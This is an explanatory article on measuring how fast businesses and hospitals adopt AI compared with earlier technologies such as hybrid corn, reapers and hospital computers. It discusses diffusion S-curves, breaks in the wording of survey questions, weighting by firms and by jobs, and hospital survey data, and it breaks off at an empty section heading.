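# How fast institutions adopt AI compared with earlier technologies, and what sets the pace

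## What it means for an institution to adopt a technology

Technology adoption is the process by which people and organizations start using a technology. Economists and sociologists call its spread through a population diffusion, and have studied it since at least the 1940s, first among farmers and later among factories, doctors and households. Hospitals, companies and public bodies are now adopting artificial intelligence, and people often say that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. Testing that claim requires a count of AI's users, a record of how earlier technologies spread, and a common scale, all of which depend on what counts as adoption.

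*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that about 75 percent of US general hospitals had machine learning in their electronic health records in 2023 and 2024. An electronic health record (EHR) is the software that stores patients' records and lets clinicians order and document care. Machine learning here mostly means models that predict something, such as a patient's risk of sepsis. The data came from a voluntary American Hospital Association survey, which a hospital's chief information officer usually fills in. The study counted a hospital as an adopter if it used any such model, so a hospital with a single model that predicts missed appointments counts the same as one that runs risk scores on every ward. The figure is a reasonable estimate of how many hospitals use at least one model, but it doesn't measure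 how many nurses look at the scores or whether patients do any better.

### Four meanings of "adoption"

People use "adoption" for at least four different events. In the loosest sense, an institution adopts a tool when somebody inside it tries the tool. Staff can do this without any decision by their employer. Employers can also adopt a tool while giving individual workers little or no say. Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, the standard sociological text on the subject, gave the example of an office buying word processors this way.

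Most published statistics count an institution as an adopter if it reports using the technology at all, under a stated survey definition. Three quarters of hospitals had adopted machine learning in this sense. Rogers defined adoption more strictly, as a decision "to make full use of an innovation". He placed implementation after that decision, followed by a period in which the adopter might still drop the innovation. A hospital that tests a model on a single ward is therefore an adopter by the survey definition but probably not by Rogers's. A hospital that has signed a contract for the whole building but not yet switched anything on is probably an adopter by Rogers's definition, though not by the survey's.

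Depth of use is how many tasks, staff or working hours the technology reaches inside an institution that has adopted it. Depth can lag far behind adoption, and researchers measure it less often. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), which describes a record-searching AI tool at the Duke health system, notes that most accounts of such systems rarely connect adoption over time with repeat use for particular tasks.

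Measurable effect comes last, in the form of lower costs, shorter waits or healthier patients. It often depends on how deeply the institution uses the technology. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* describes how Cleveland Clinic rolled out software that listens to medical visits and drafts the notes. It cites evidence that some benefits grow with the share of eligible visits in which clinicians use the software. But heavy use does not prove an effect, and the Duke study did not examine clinical outcomes. Rogers similarly complained that researchers in his own field had paid more attention to the decision to adopt than to implementation or consequences.

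### One hospital, 1965 to 1975

El Camino Hospital, a community hospital in Mountain View, California, reached these points years apart. According to IEEE Milestones' *Pioneering Medical Informatics, 1965-1974*, the aerospace firm Lockheed Missiles and Space Company began working with the hospital in 1965 on a computer system that doctors and nurses would use directly. Implementation began in 1968. Nurse Marilyn Davis had the system on her unit in 1969, and Healthcare Innovation's *El Camino Turns the Page* describes her as perhaps the first medical professional to use it.

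Lockheed handed the project to another company, Technicon, in May 1971, and work began to install the system and test it under everyday hospital conditions. The hospital's board did not make the system permanent until August 1974. The newspaper story *Hospital OK's Computerized* (1974) reports that the board found the system medically practical and economically advantageous, and that it cost $67,379 a month.

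The board's verdict was a purchasing decision, and measurement took a separate effort that federal officials had started well before. Watson (1977) recounts that in late 1970, amid alarm about rising costs and falling productivity in hospitals, a federal health research center asked for proposals for a comprehensive study of a hospital-wide system. By June 1971 the center had reviewed about 18 candidates. The resulting work at El Camino includes *Evaluation of the Implementation of a Medical Information System* (Barrett, Barnum and colleagues, 1975), which came out ten years after Lockheed began.

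El Camino's adoption date depends on the definition. A survey that counted any use would have listed the hospital as an adopter in 1969. Rogers's definition better fits 1971, when the hospital signed a commercial contract, or 1974, when its board voted. Counting from 1965, the technology took four years to reach the hospital by the first date and nine by the last. Anyone who dated the old system by the board's vote and a new AI tool by its first ward would find AI five years faster, solely because of the difference in definition.

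El Camino also gives a favorable picture of adoption. *Computers, Systems Theory, and the Making of a Wired Hospital* (Plotnick, 2010) recounts that many people at the time thought medicine too complex for systems engineering, and IEEE Milestones contrasts the project's success with early attempts by IBM, General Electric and others. Hospitals that abandoned their projects would have a start date but no later adoption dates.

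### The S-curve

Plot the share of institutions that have adopted a technology against time, and the line usually looks like a stretched S. It starts slowly, steepens in the middle and levels off. The economist Zvi Griliches turned this shape into a measuring instrument. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied how American farmers switched to hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing selected inbred lines. He fitted a logistic curve to the data for each state and crop-reporting district:

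share(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + b·t)))

K is the ceiling, the share at which the curve levels off. a sets when the curve starts to rise, and b, the logistic growth rate, sets how fast it rises. Rearranging gives ln(share / (K − share)) = a + b·t, which is a straight line when plotted against time, so b is the yearly change in the left-hand side. According to *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), hybrid seed goes from 12 to 88 percent of the corn acreage in four years at a rate of 1, and in eight years at a rate of 0.5.

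He attributed the differences between places mostly to profit. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more nearly everywhere, so they added more bushels per acre on rich land, and farmers there switched faster, as did farmers with more acres of corn. The starting dates depended more on the sellers. Hybrid seed reached 10 percent of the acreage by 1936 in parts of Iowa and only after 1948 in parts of Alabama, because breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality and few good ones existed for the South before the mid-1940s. The late start therefore doesn't show that Alabama farmers were slow to adopt.

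Griliches's data also distinguish whether farmers used hybrid seed from how much of their corn they planted with it. Almost no Iowa farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed the first time he tried it, so the share of farmers who had tried it was higher than the share of corn acreage planted with it.

None of this fully explains why farmers in the same district, who could buy similar seed at a similar price, did not all switch in the same year. Economists have two standard explanations.

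One explanation for S-shaped adoption curves is that adopters differ in what they gain. Paul David, an economic historian, developed this explanation for the mechanical reaper in the American Midwest before the Civil War and restated it in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (2003). A reaper cost the same regardless of the size of a farmer's wheat crop, so it paid for itself only above a certain acreage. Large farms bought first, and smaller ones followed as the machine became cheaper relative to harvest labor and McCormick improved the design. Even if every farmer had known all about reapers from the first day, the curve would still have been S-shaped, provided that most farms were of middling size and the break-even acreage fell steadily through the range of farm sizes.

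The other answer is that adopters learn from and imitate one another. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, tested a model of this kind on twelve innovations in four industries and found the data consistent with it. Among the innovations he studied were diesel locomotives and continuous mining machines. As David reconstructs the reasoning, information passes by word of mouth in chance meetings between firms that have the technology and firms that do not. If P is the share that has adopted, such meetings happen in proportion to P × (1 − P), which gives

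dP/dt = φ · P · (1 − P)

where φ reflects how readily a newly informed firm adopts. With φ at 0.5, adoption grows by about 2.4 percentage points a year when 5 percent have adopted, because there are few firms to learn from. It grows by 12.5 points a year at the halfway mark. At 95 percent it is back to 2.4, because few firms remain to be told. The solution of the equation is the logistic curve. The Bass model, the usual forecasting equation in marketing, belongs to the same family.

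The two explanations can produce the same adoption curve, so nobody can tell from the curve alone which process produced it. David showed that if the break-even size falls at a constant rate λ, and the sizes of potential adopters follow a bell-like (log-logistic) distribution with narrowness γ, the share of adopters also follows a logistic curve, with a growth rate of γ × λ. If the break-even size falls at 25 percent a year and γ is 2, the growth rate is 0.5, the same as in the imitation example.

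The difference matters for a forecast, though. Institutions that haven't adopted a technology because they know too little about it will do so over time, as they see their neighbors use it. If cost holds them back, including the cost of retraining staff and rearranging work, adoption will stop when the technology stops getting cheaper or better, and informing them will do little. Most real cases probably involve some of both. Hall (2004) notes in *Innovation and Diffusion*, a survey of the field, that combining the two mechanisms reinforces the S-shaped adoption curve.

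Sociologists resisted Griliches's emphasis on profit. Rogers, who came out of rural sociology, explained the speed of adoption by how adopters perceive an innovation's advantage over what they have, its fit with their habits, its complexity, and how easily they can try it and see results. He also stressed the influence of the group around the adopter. In two Korean villages where the national family-planning program had promoted contraception equally, 57 percent of women in one and 26 percent in the other used it, and Rogers attributed much of such differences to local norms. On the corn dispute, Hall judges that both economic and social factors probably mattered, though the economic ones alone explained the differences between states fairly well. That seems right, and social factors may still help explain which particular farmer or hospital adopts first.

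Hall adds that an institution is choosing between adopting now and adopting later, a point both camps tended to overlook. Much of the cost comes at the start and the buyer cannot get it back, so waiting to see how things turn out has value, and a slow start can be sensible. The same up-front costs explain why institutions seldom go back once they have adopted. The exceptions are mostly practices, such as the management fad of quality circles, that cost little to start or abandon. Software rented by the month may fall between these two cases.

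David pointed out that when all the states' corn data are pooled, the national curve is longer and flatter than the curves for many individual states, because it mixes early starters with late ones. A technology measured across a whole country will therefore look slower than one measured in a single industry or region, even if each group of users moved at the same speed.

### The ceiling

The ceiling is the share of institutions that will ever adopt. It need not be 100 percent. By 1959 nearly all the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid, while western Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas had leveled off at roughly 30 to 60 percent, because on dry land with poor and unreliable yields the seed often did not pay. Griliches warned that a ceiling is not fixed either, and that better hybrids or a better market for corn would raise it. Electric motors supplied about 4 percent of the horsepower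 in US manufacturing in 1898 and leveled off near 90 percent around 1940, in the series Hall presents. (Share of horsepower is a measure of depth. The share of factories with at least one motor would trace a different curve.)

The early years of a curve carry very little information about where it will end. When the share is far below the ceiling, the logistic curve is almost pure exponential growth at rate b, and K has hardly any influence on it. Suppose two technologies each start at 1 percent and grow at a rate of 0.5, one headed for 30 percent and the other for 90:

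| Years since 1 percent | Ceiling of 30 percent | Ceiling of 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 12.3 | 16.6 |
| 10 | 25.1 | 56.3 |

After four years the gap is less than one percentage point, which could easily fall within the sampling error of an ordinary survey. After ten years one technology has more than twice as many adopters as the other. Forecasters also have to estimate the growth rate from the same few points, so it can take them even longer to distinguish a slightly faster curve with a low ceiling from a slightly slower one with a high ceiling. To tell them apart sooner, they need outside evidence about who stands to gain, such as the yields and farm sizes Griliches used.

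### General-purpose technologies and the order of work

A general-purpose technology is used in most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and makes further invention more productive in the industries that use it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) proposed the idea in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* and gave the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer as likely examples.

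The S-curve is hard to apply to this kind of technology, because each improvement lowers the threshold at which adoption is worthwhile and can raise the maximum level of adoption while adoption is still growing. People who compare AI with electricity or computers usually assume that AI is this kind of technology.

Making or checking a comparison between the adoption of AI and of earlier technologies takes five steps, in order. The first is to count AI's adopters under a stated definition. The second is to compare them with the adopters of older technologies, using as similar a definition as the records allow and the same kind of starting date. The third is to explain why some technologies spread faster than others, because the growth rate of a technology that spread on government money is a poor guide to one that spreads without it. The fourth is to fit a forecasting model and score past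 forecasts made with such models, to learn how large their errors tend to be. Adjusting for the ways AI differs from earlier technologies comes last, because it needs a number to adjust.

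## Counting the businesses that use AI

The US Census Bureau has surveyed businesses about AI every two weeks since September 2023. At the end of 2025, it estimated that 18 percent of US firms used AI. Two other American surveys from the same autumn produced figures of 41, 54 and 78 percent between them. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared the three surveys for the Federal Reserve and judged the Census survey the best source for the share of businesses that have adopted AI. The other two measure something else, which may explain some of the gap.

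### The Business Trends and Outlook Survey

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) samples about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with at least one employee, which leaves out self-employed people without staff. The Bureau splits the sample into six panels of 200,000 and sends the questionnaire to each in turn, so a given business answers once every twelve weeks.

About one business in ten responds to the Census Bureau's survey. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, counted roughly 117,000 responses between November 2025 and February 2026. That is a very large sample, but the results could still be biased if firms that use AI are more or less willing to respond than firms that don't. According to the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, the Bureau does not edit the answers, so the statistic depends on what each respondent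 knows and takes "AI" to mean.

The Bureau has worded its AI question in three ways. Each version refers to the previous two weeks.

| Collection period | What the question covered | Share of firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to November 2025 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7 percent, rising to about 10 |
| November 17, 2025 to October 18, 2026 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3 percent, rising to 24.6 |
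| From October 19, 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI", in any business function | 24.2 percent, then 25.0 |

The figures under the first wording come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The later figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, in which Kent Applied, a health care consultancy, tabulates every release.

The Census Bureau's first wording was narrow because the Bureau wanted to capture AI's part in production, not simple tasks like drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software, objected in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that "goods and services" is vague to most respondents. Ramp argued that a software company would not know how to answer, and that the question left out finance, sales and customer service, where firms use AI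 heavily. The narrow question is useful for learning whether AI is changing what firms produce, but Ramp's complaint is fair if the aim is to count all the firms that use AI.

### Why the series do not join

The share of firms reporting that they used AI rose from about 10 percent to 17.3 percent when the survey question changed. Few of the additional firms can have started using AI in the few weeks between the two surveys. The rest had already been using it for marketing, bookkeeping or something else they did not regard as producing goods or services.

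Drawing one line through both series would distort any measure of speed. Assuming a ceiling of 100 percent, the first series has a logistic growth rate of about 0.55 a year if it ends at the 9.7 percent that the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites for early August 2025. The second has a rate of about 0.5. A single line from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 24.6 percent in October 2026 gives about 0.7. At that rate, a technology would go from 12 to 88 percent in less than six years, compared with eight years at 0.5. This difference is entirely due to the change of question.

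Multiplying the older figures by a constant doesn't make them comparable with the newer ones either, because the jump differed by industry. Allen found that measured adoption rose by 47 percent in professional services (10.6 percentage points) and by 159 percent in manufacturing (7.5 points). A law firm that drafts documents with AI uses it to produce its service, so it probably answered yes to both questions. A manufacturer that uses AI only to write advertisements would have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Anyone who wants a growth rate should compute it within each series and leave a gap between the two on the chart.

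The third wording followed a September 2026 executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the question now refers to "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The Bureau also replaced technical examples, such as machine learning and voice recognition, with everyday ones, such as coding, pricing and customer service. The unfamiliar name might lower the count, while the more recognizable examples might raise it.

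Each panel returns after twelve weeks, so the fairest way to check the new wording's effect, if a rough one, is to compare each survey with the one six releases earlier. Measured this way, the share rose 2.4 and 2.6 points in the first two surveys with the new wording, and 3.2, 2.1 and 3.1 points in the three surveys before the change. The rewording has made no visible difference so far, though two surveys are limited evidence.

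The same design makes two-week changes unreliable, especially within a single industry. Among health care and social assistance businesses, the share went from 21.6 percent in late January 2026 to 18.6 percent in early February and back to 21.8 percent two weeks later, with different firms answering each time. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, puts the standard errors of BTOS sector estimates at about one to three points, so a swing of that size is ordinary noise. Averaging six consecutive surveys covers every panel once and removes much of this noise.

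### Weighting by firms and by jobs

The headline BTOS share counts every firm once, so a three-person bakery and a bank with 50,000 employees carry equal weight. An employment-weighted share counts each firm in proportion to its staff. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the share using AI between November 2025 and January 2026 at 18 percent by the first method and 32 percent by the second.

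The gap arises because large firms are rare, employ most people and are more likely to use AI. The table reproduces the gap for early October 2026, using the size distribution of US firms that Allen reports and the adoption rates by size that Willison charted. The rate for the smallest group is an approximate average of the rates for four narrower groups.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI | Adds to firm-weighted share | Adds to job-weighted share |
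|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | about 23% | 21.9 | 6.1 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | about 23 | about 34 |

Firms with at least 250 employees account for two thirds of the job-weighted figure and almost none of the firm-weighted one. A firm-weighted series therefore mostly reflects small businesses, and it could stay flat even if every large employer adopted AI.

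The job-weighted share is the share of workers whose firm uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves. If the marketing department of a 10,000-person company uses AI and nobody else there does, all 10,000 jobs count toward the share.

The gap between firm-weighted and employment-weighted rates of AI use predates generative AI. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) analyzed a 2018 Census survey of 850,000 firms that asked about five technologies, including machine learning and automated guided vehicles. Fewer than 6 percent of firms used any of them, but the share was just over 18 percent when weighted by employment. The lower firm-weighted figure of 3.7 percent for September 2023 does not show that AI use fell, because the two surveys asked different questions.

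### Differences by size and sector

AI adoption does not rise smoothly with firm size. In October 2026, 23.3 percent of firms with one to four employees used AI, compared with 21.1 percent of firms with five to nine. Above 20 employees, the rate climbs steadily. Allen mentions research finding that young firms, which tend to be small, are active users of AI. This may raise the rate among the smallest firms.

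Only about 2 percent of BTOS responses, or some 440 per survey, come from firms with at least 250 employees, and this small sample has misled readers. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of BTOS data in which AI use among these firms seemed to slip from around 14 percent to 12. Chance alone could move a single survey's result by three points either way, and the six-survey average used in the chart by a little over one point, so the dip was barely distinguishable from noise. The Bureau dropped the old wording two months after the chart appeared, so nobody can tell whether the old series would have recovered. Under the broader question, the share for these firms rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October.

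AI use varies more by sector than by firm size. As of early May 2026, the Census Bureau found that 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector (mostly software, publishing and telecommunications) used AI, compared with 33.9 percent in finance and insurance and around 14 percent in retail. The overall rate was 19.8 percent. The wording of the survey question also affects these gaps. In August 2025, under the narrow wording, the rate in the information sector was about ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants. By the end of the year, under the broad wording, it was less than five times as high, at 37 percent compared with 8 percent.

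Sector labels follow the official industry classification. Allen points out that it counts drug companies as manufacturing and life-science research firms as professional services, so neither appears under health care.

### What workers and executives report

The Real-Time Population Survey asks workers themselves whether they use generative AI for their job. In November 2025, 41 percent of the workforce did. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, last updated in November 2026, shows the share rising toward 50 percent in this survey and Gallup's, but falling in Hartley and colleagues' worker survey.

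Worker surveys and BTOS rank industries in almost the same order, though at very different levels. Allen's figures for the end of 2025 show it:

| Sector | Firms using AI (BTOS) | Workers using generative AI for their job |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate and rental | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 8% | 21% |

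Part of the difference comes from whom each survey reaches. A random sample of workers contains mostly people at larger employers, which are more likely to use AI. Workers can also use a chatbot without their employer having decided to adopt AI. The Census Bureau captured some of this use by asking firms separately about worker tasks. Workers used AI in their tasks at 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms used it in a business function.

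These reasons do not fully explain the gap. If 41 percent of workers use generative AI, at least 41 percent must work for an employer where somebody uses it, and the true share must be well above that unless nearly everyone at those employers uses AI. Yet BTOS finds that only 32 percent of jobs are at firms that use AI in a business function, and 41 percent are at firms whose workers use it in their tasks. BTOS leaves out government employers and self-employed people without employees, which may explain a little of the gap. For the rest, either the people who fill in Census forms don't know about much of their colleagues' AI use, or workers overstate their own. The first seems more likely in large firms, where one person answers for thousands of workers.

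Surveys of executives give the highest figures. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty found that 78 percent of workers were at firms that used AI, and 54 percent were at firms that used large language models. Allen thinks the makeup of the samples is probably the biggest reason these figures exceed the 18 percent in BTOS. Firms with at least 250 employees made up 27 percent of the Atlanta responses and 2 percent of those to BTOS. But the Census Bureau's employment-weighted figure is 32 percent, so weighting explains only about 14 points of the 60-point gap.

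The rest of the gap must come mainly from differences in the questions and in who answers them. The Atlanta survey gave executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and image processing, and counted a firm as an adopter if they said yes to any of them. A list reminds people of technologies they would not think of if asked an open question. Executives may also know more about their firms than whoever fills in a Census form, or feel pressure to report that they are keeping up. Lack of knowledge among BTOS respondents cannot explain the whole gap, since only 10 to 11 percent answered that they did not know. Even if all those firms used AI, the BTOS figure would rise from 18 percent to less than 30.

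*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an even higher figure from the consulting firm McKinsey. In McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026, nearly nine in ten of 1,719 respondents across 97 countries said their organization regularly used AI in at least one business function. Big organizations can reach this threshold easily because they have many departments. If each department has a 20 percent chance of using AI, independently of the others, a company with two departments has a 36 percent chance of counting as an adopter, and a company with ten has an 89 percent chance. The share of organizations counted as adopters can therefore approach 100 percent while most departments still don't use AI.

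Payment records don't depend on what respondents know or admit, but they have other problems. Ramp counted businesses that pay for AI products and put adoption at 46.6 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses Ramp's index, states that "more than half of all businesses" were paying for AI by September 2026. In the same month, BTOS found about 24 percent using it at all. Ramp's data cover only its own customers, who chose a modern spending platform and are unlikely to be typical of the bakeries and building firms that dominate the Census count. "More than half of Ramp's customers" would be a safer reading. Payment data also miss firms whose staff use only free tools.

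### How often people use it

All of these measures count an organization or a worker as an adopter after very little use. In the Real-Time Population Survey of November 2025, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their job at all, 35 percent had done so in the previous week, and only 12 percent did so daily. Allen notes that daily use had grown by 32 percent in a year, about as fast as use overall. In a mid-2025 Gallup survey, daily use was lower, at 8 percent of workers.

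Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI and that more than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

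The depth of AI use within adopting firms is similarly modest. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of these firms used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Asking workers whether they "use AI for your job" is vague, so Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, asked about specific tasks. They used a government database to find the ten most important tasks in each respondent's occupation, then asked which of those tasks the person did and which they did with AI. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a shorter account of the same research on nearly 14,000 workers, sums up the result as "widespread but shallow". Comparing AI with earlier general-purpose technologies, as Esposito and Zhang do in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), requires first choosing which of these levels of use to compare.

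### The European count

Official statistics outside the United States have similar breaks. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys enterprises with at least ten employees once a year. According to *The Agentic Economy* (2026), the share using AI rose from 13.5 percent in 2024 to 20.0 percent in 2025. But the 2025 questionnaire added a category for AI that generates images, video and audio, so firms whose only AI was an image generator could be counted for the first time. The published totals do not separate these firms from those that had newly adopted AI.

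The 20.0 percent also looks slightly higher than the 17 to 18 percent in BTOS at the end of 2025. Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms, but BTOS includes them, and most US employers have fewer than five staff. Comparing the two figures therefore does not establish which economy is ahead.

### Questions to ask of an adoption figure

1. What counted as use? Check whether the question covered production or any function, all AI or only generative AI, and whether respondents chose from a list.
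2. Over what period, and how often? Any use and daily use give very different shares.
3. Who answered, and how much of the organization could that person see?
4. Is it a percentage of firms, of jobs at firms that use AI, or of workers who use it?
5. Which organizations could have been in the sample? Look for a minimum size, a missing public sector, a low response rate, or a single vendor's customers.
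6. Did the question, the examples or the list of technologies change between the two dates? If so, compute growth on each side of the break.
7. Is the change larger than the sampling error, especially for one sector or size class?
8. Is it current use or a plan? BTOS also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and TechInformed reports that those expectations ran too high in 2023 and came close by late 2025.

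## Counting the hospitals and doctors that use AI

The best count of AI in American hospitals comes from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of information technology (the AHA IT survey). The AHA has run it with federal funding since 2008 and added questions about AI in 2023. More than half of nonfederal acute care (short-term treatment) hospitals respond each year, compared with about one in ten businesses for the Census Bureau's BTOS.

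| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals responding | 2,547 | 2,253 | 2,351 |
| Response rate | 58% | 51% | 55% |
| Predictive AI integrated with the EHR | 66% | 71% | 57% (new wording) |
| Generative AI integrated with the EHR | – | 31.5% | 61% |
| Predictive AI, inside or outside the EHR | – | – | 69% |
| Generative AI, inside or outside the EHR | – | – | 77% |
| Any AI | – | – | 81% |

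Predictive AI estimates a risk or an outcome, and generative AI produces text, images or code. The predictive AI figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. The 2024 figure for generative AI comes from Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. The 2025 figures come from Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. One sentence in that paper gives 66 percent for predictive AI, but that is the share of hospitals using both kinds. Its table and conclusion both give 69 percent.

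Huang and colleagues found that hospitals that don't respond tend to be smaller, more rural and less often part of a hospital system. All these researchers correct for this by giving more weight to respondents that resemble the missing hospitals, but they can correct only for characteristics they observe. If the rate of AI use among the missing hospitals were 10 percentage points lower than among respondents with the same observed characteristics, the true national figure for 2025 would be 4 or 5 points below the published one.

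### The jump in generative AI

The share of hospitals using generative AI integrated with the EHR almost doubled in a year, from 32 percent to 61 percent in 2025. Hospitals' own plans a year earlier had implied 56 percent. Richwine and colleagues report a larger rise, from 32 percent to 77, but the 32 percent comes from Everson's team, who counted only generative AI integrated with the EHR. In 2025 the AHA asked separately about tools inside and outside the EHR, and the 77 percent includes hospitals that said yes to either question.

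The correction makes a large difference to the estimated speed. Assuming a ceiling of 100 percent, a rise from 31.5 to 61 percent gives a logistic growth rate of about 1.2 a year, and a rise to 77 percent gives 2.0. At 2.0 a technology takes two years to go from 12 to 88 percent, and at 1.2 it takes a little over three. Even the lower rate is more than double the rate of about 0.5 for US businesses in BTOS, though BTOS covers all kinds of AI. The lower rate is also provisional because it rests on two points, and it rises to 1.4 if the ceiling is 90 percent.

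The 61 percent and the 31.5 percent are otherwise fairly comparable. Both teams counted hospitals that answered "don't know" as not using generative AI. The 2024 question covered use by the "hospital or health system", but in 2025 the AHA asked only about the hospital. Some hospitals may have said yes in 2024 because a sister hospital used the technology, in which case growth was slightly faster than these figures show.

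In 2025, 16 percent of all hospitals used generative AI only outside the EHR. No figure exists for 2024. The share was presumably smaller then, but it was not zero, so nobody can calculate how fast the broader measure grew.

### Did hospitals give up predictive AI?

The drop in the table from 71 to 57 percent of hospitals using predictive AI in the EHR is much more likely to reflect a change in method than a real decline. A real decline would mean that about one hospital in seven had switched off its risk scores, or moved them out of the EHR, within a year.

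A small part of the drop comes from how the researchers treated "don't know" answers. Chang and colleagues left out hospitals that gave this answer, while Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users. Everson and colleagues also counted them as non-users and found that 68.5 percent of hospitals in the 2024 survey used predictive AI in the EHR. That still leaves a drop of more than 11 points.

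Differences between the questionnaires probably explain most of the rest. In 2023 and 2024 the AHA asked about predictive models that show their results in the EHR or in an app that the EHR contains or launches. In 2025 it asked whether models were "integrated into your EHR" and, separately, whether the hospital used any that were not. If a nurse clicked a button in the patient's record and a sepsis score opened in another company's window, the hospital would have counted as a user in 2024. In 2025 the hospital could reasonably have reported the same tool as "not integrated". The AHA also told respondents in 2025 to leave generative AI out of the machine learning category, an instruction missing from the earlier answer options.

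Hospitals' answers about particular uses of predictive AI show no decline. In 2024, about nine in ten hospitals with predictive AI used it to predict inpatients' risks, or roughly 65 percent of all hospitals. In 2025, 70 percent of all hospitals did. Of the 2,203 hospitals analyzed in 2025, 1,605 said they used predictive AI. By a broader definition, which counts any hospital that reported at least one predictive use, the number was 1,712, or 78 percent before weighting. A similarly broad definition gives 81 percent for 2024, but the lists of uses were not identical, so a three-point difference means little.

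The predictive series therefore breaks after 2024, as the BTOS series did when the Census Bureau changed its question. It can be used to estimate growth only from 2023 to 2024. That rate is about 0.23 a year, but sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.36.

The break also weakens the finding that generative AI has overtaken predictive AI. Generative AI leads by 77 percent to 69 percent in the published figures. But 1,758 hospitals ticked at least one use of generative AI and 1,712 ticked at least one use of predictive AI, so it is safer to conclude that generative AI has caught up.

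In this survey, "predictive AI" also includes conventional statistical formulas such as APACHE IV, which scores how ill intensive care patients are. In 2024, 52 percent of hospitals had machine learning models in the EHR and another 16 percent had only conventional ones. The 52 percent figure is the right starting point for comparing the spread of machine learning with that of an older technology.

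Researchers get different totals even from the same year's answers. Huang and colleagues put the share of hospitals with any predictive model at 73 to 76 percent in 2023 and 2024, compared with 66 and 71 percent in the federal figures. They analyzed fewer responses, so the gap probably arose because the two teams dropped different incomplete answers. A growth rate calculated from one team's figure for the first year and the other's for the second could be off by more than the whole year's change.

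### Small hospitals, large hospitals and hospital systems

Like the headline BTOS share, the AHA figures count every institution once. Half of the hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and about one in nine has 400 or more. In 2024, 59 percent of small hospitals used predictive AI in the EHR, compared with 80 percent of medium-sized and 96 percent of large ones. The average across all hospitals is the published 71 percent.

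Weighting hospitals by beds would give a higher figure. If small hospitals average 40 beds, medium ones 200 and large ones 600 (round numbers chosen for illustration), about 84 percent of beds were in hospitals that used predictive AI. A patient's chance of being in such a hospital is therefore higher than the unweighted figure, though the hospital may never run the model on that patient's record.

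Belonging to a hospital system makes an even larger difference. In 2024, 86 percent of hospitals in systems used predictive AI, compared with 37 percent of independent ones. About seven in ten hospitals belong to a system, and one purchase by a system's head office can change the answers of dozens of hospitals at once. The national share can therefore jump when a few large systems adopt AI. The sample of about 2,000 hospitals also contains fewer than 2,000 separate decisions, so the true margin of error is wider than the usual formula gives.

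Generative AI may be spreading more evenly across hospitals than predictive AI. Critical access hospitals are mostly remote and have at most about 25 beds. Richwine and colleagues found that in 2025 these hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, after adjusting for size, finances, EHR vendor and other characteristics. For generative AI the gap was 3 points, within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that hospitals see note-taking software, which uses generative AI, as less risky, and that it depends less on well-organized patient data.

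### How much of the hospital uses it

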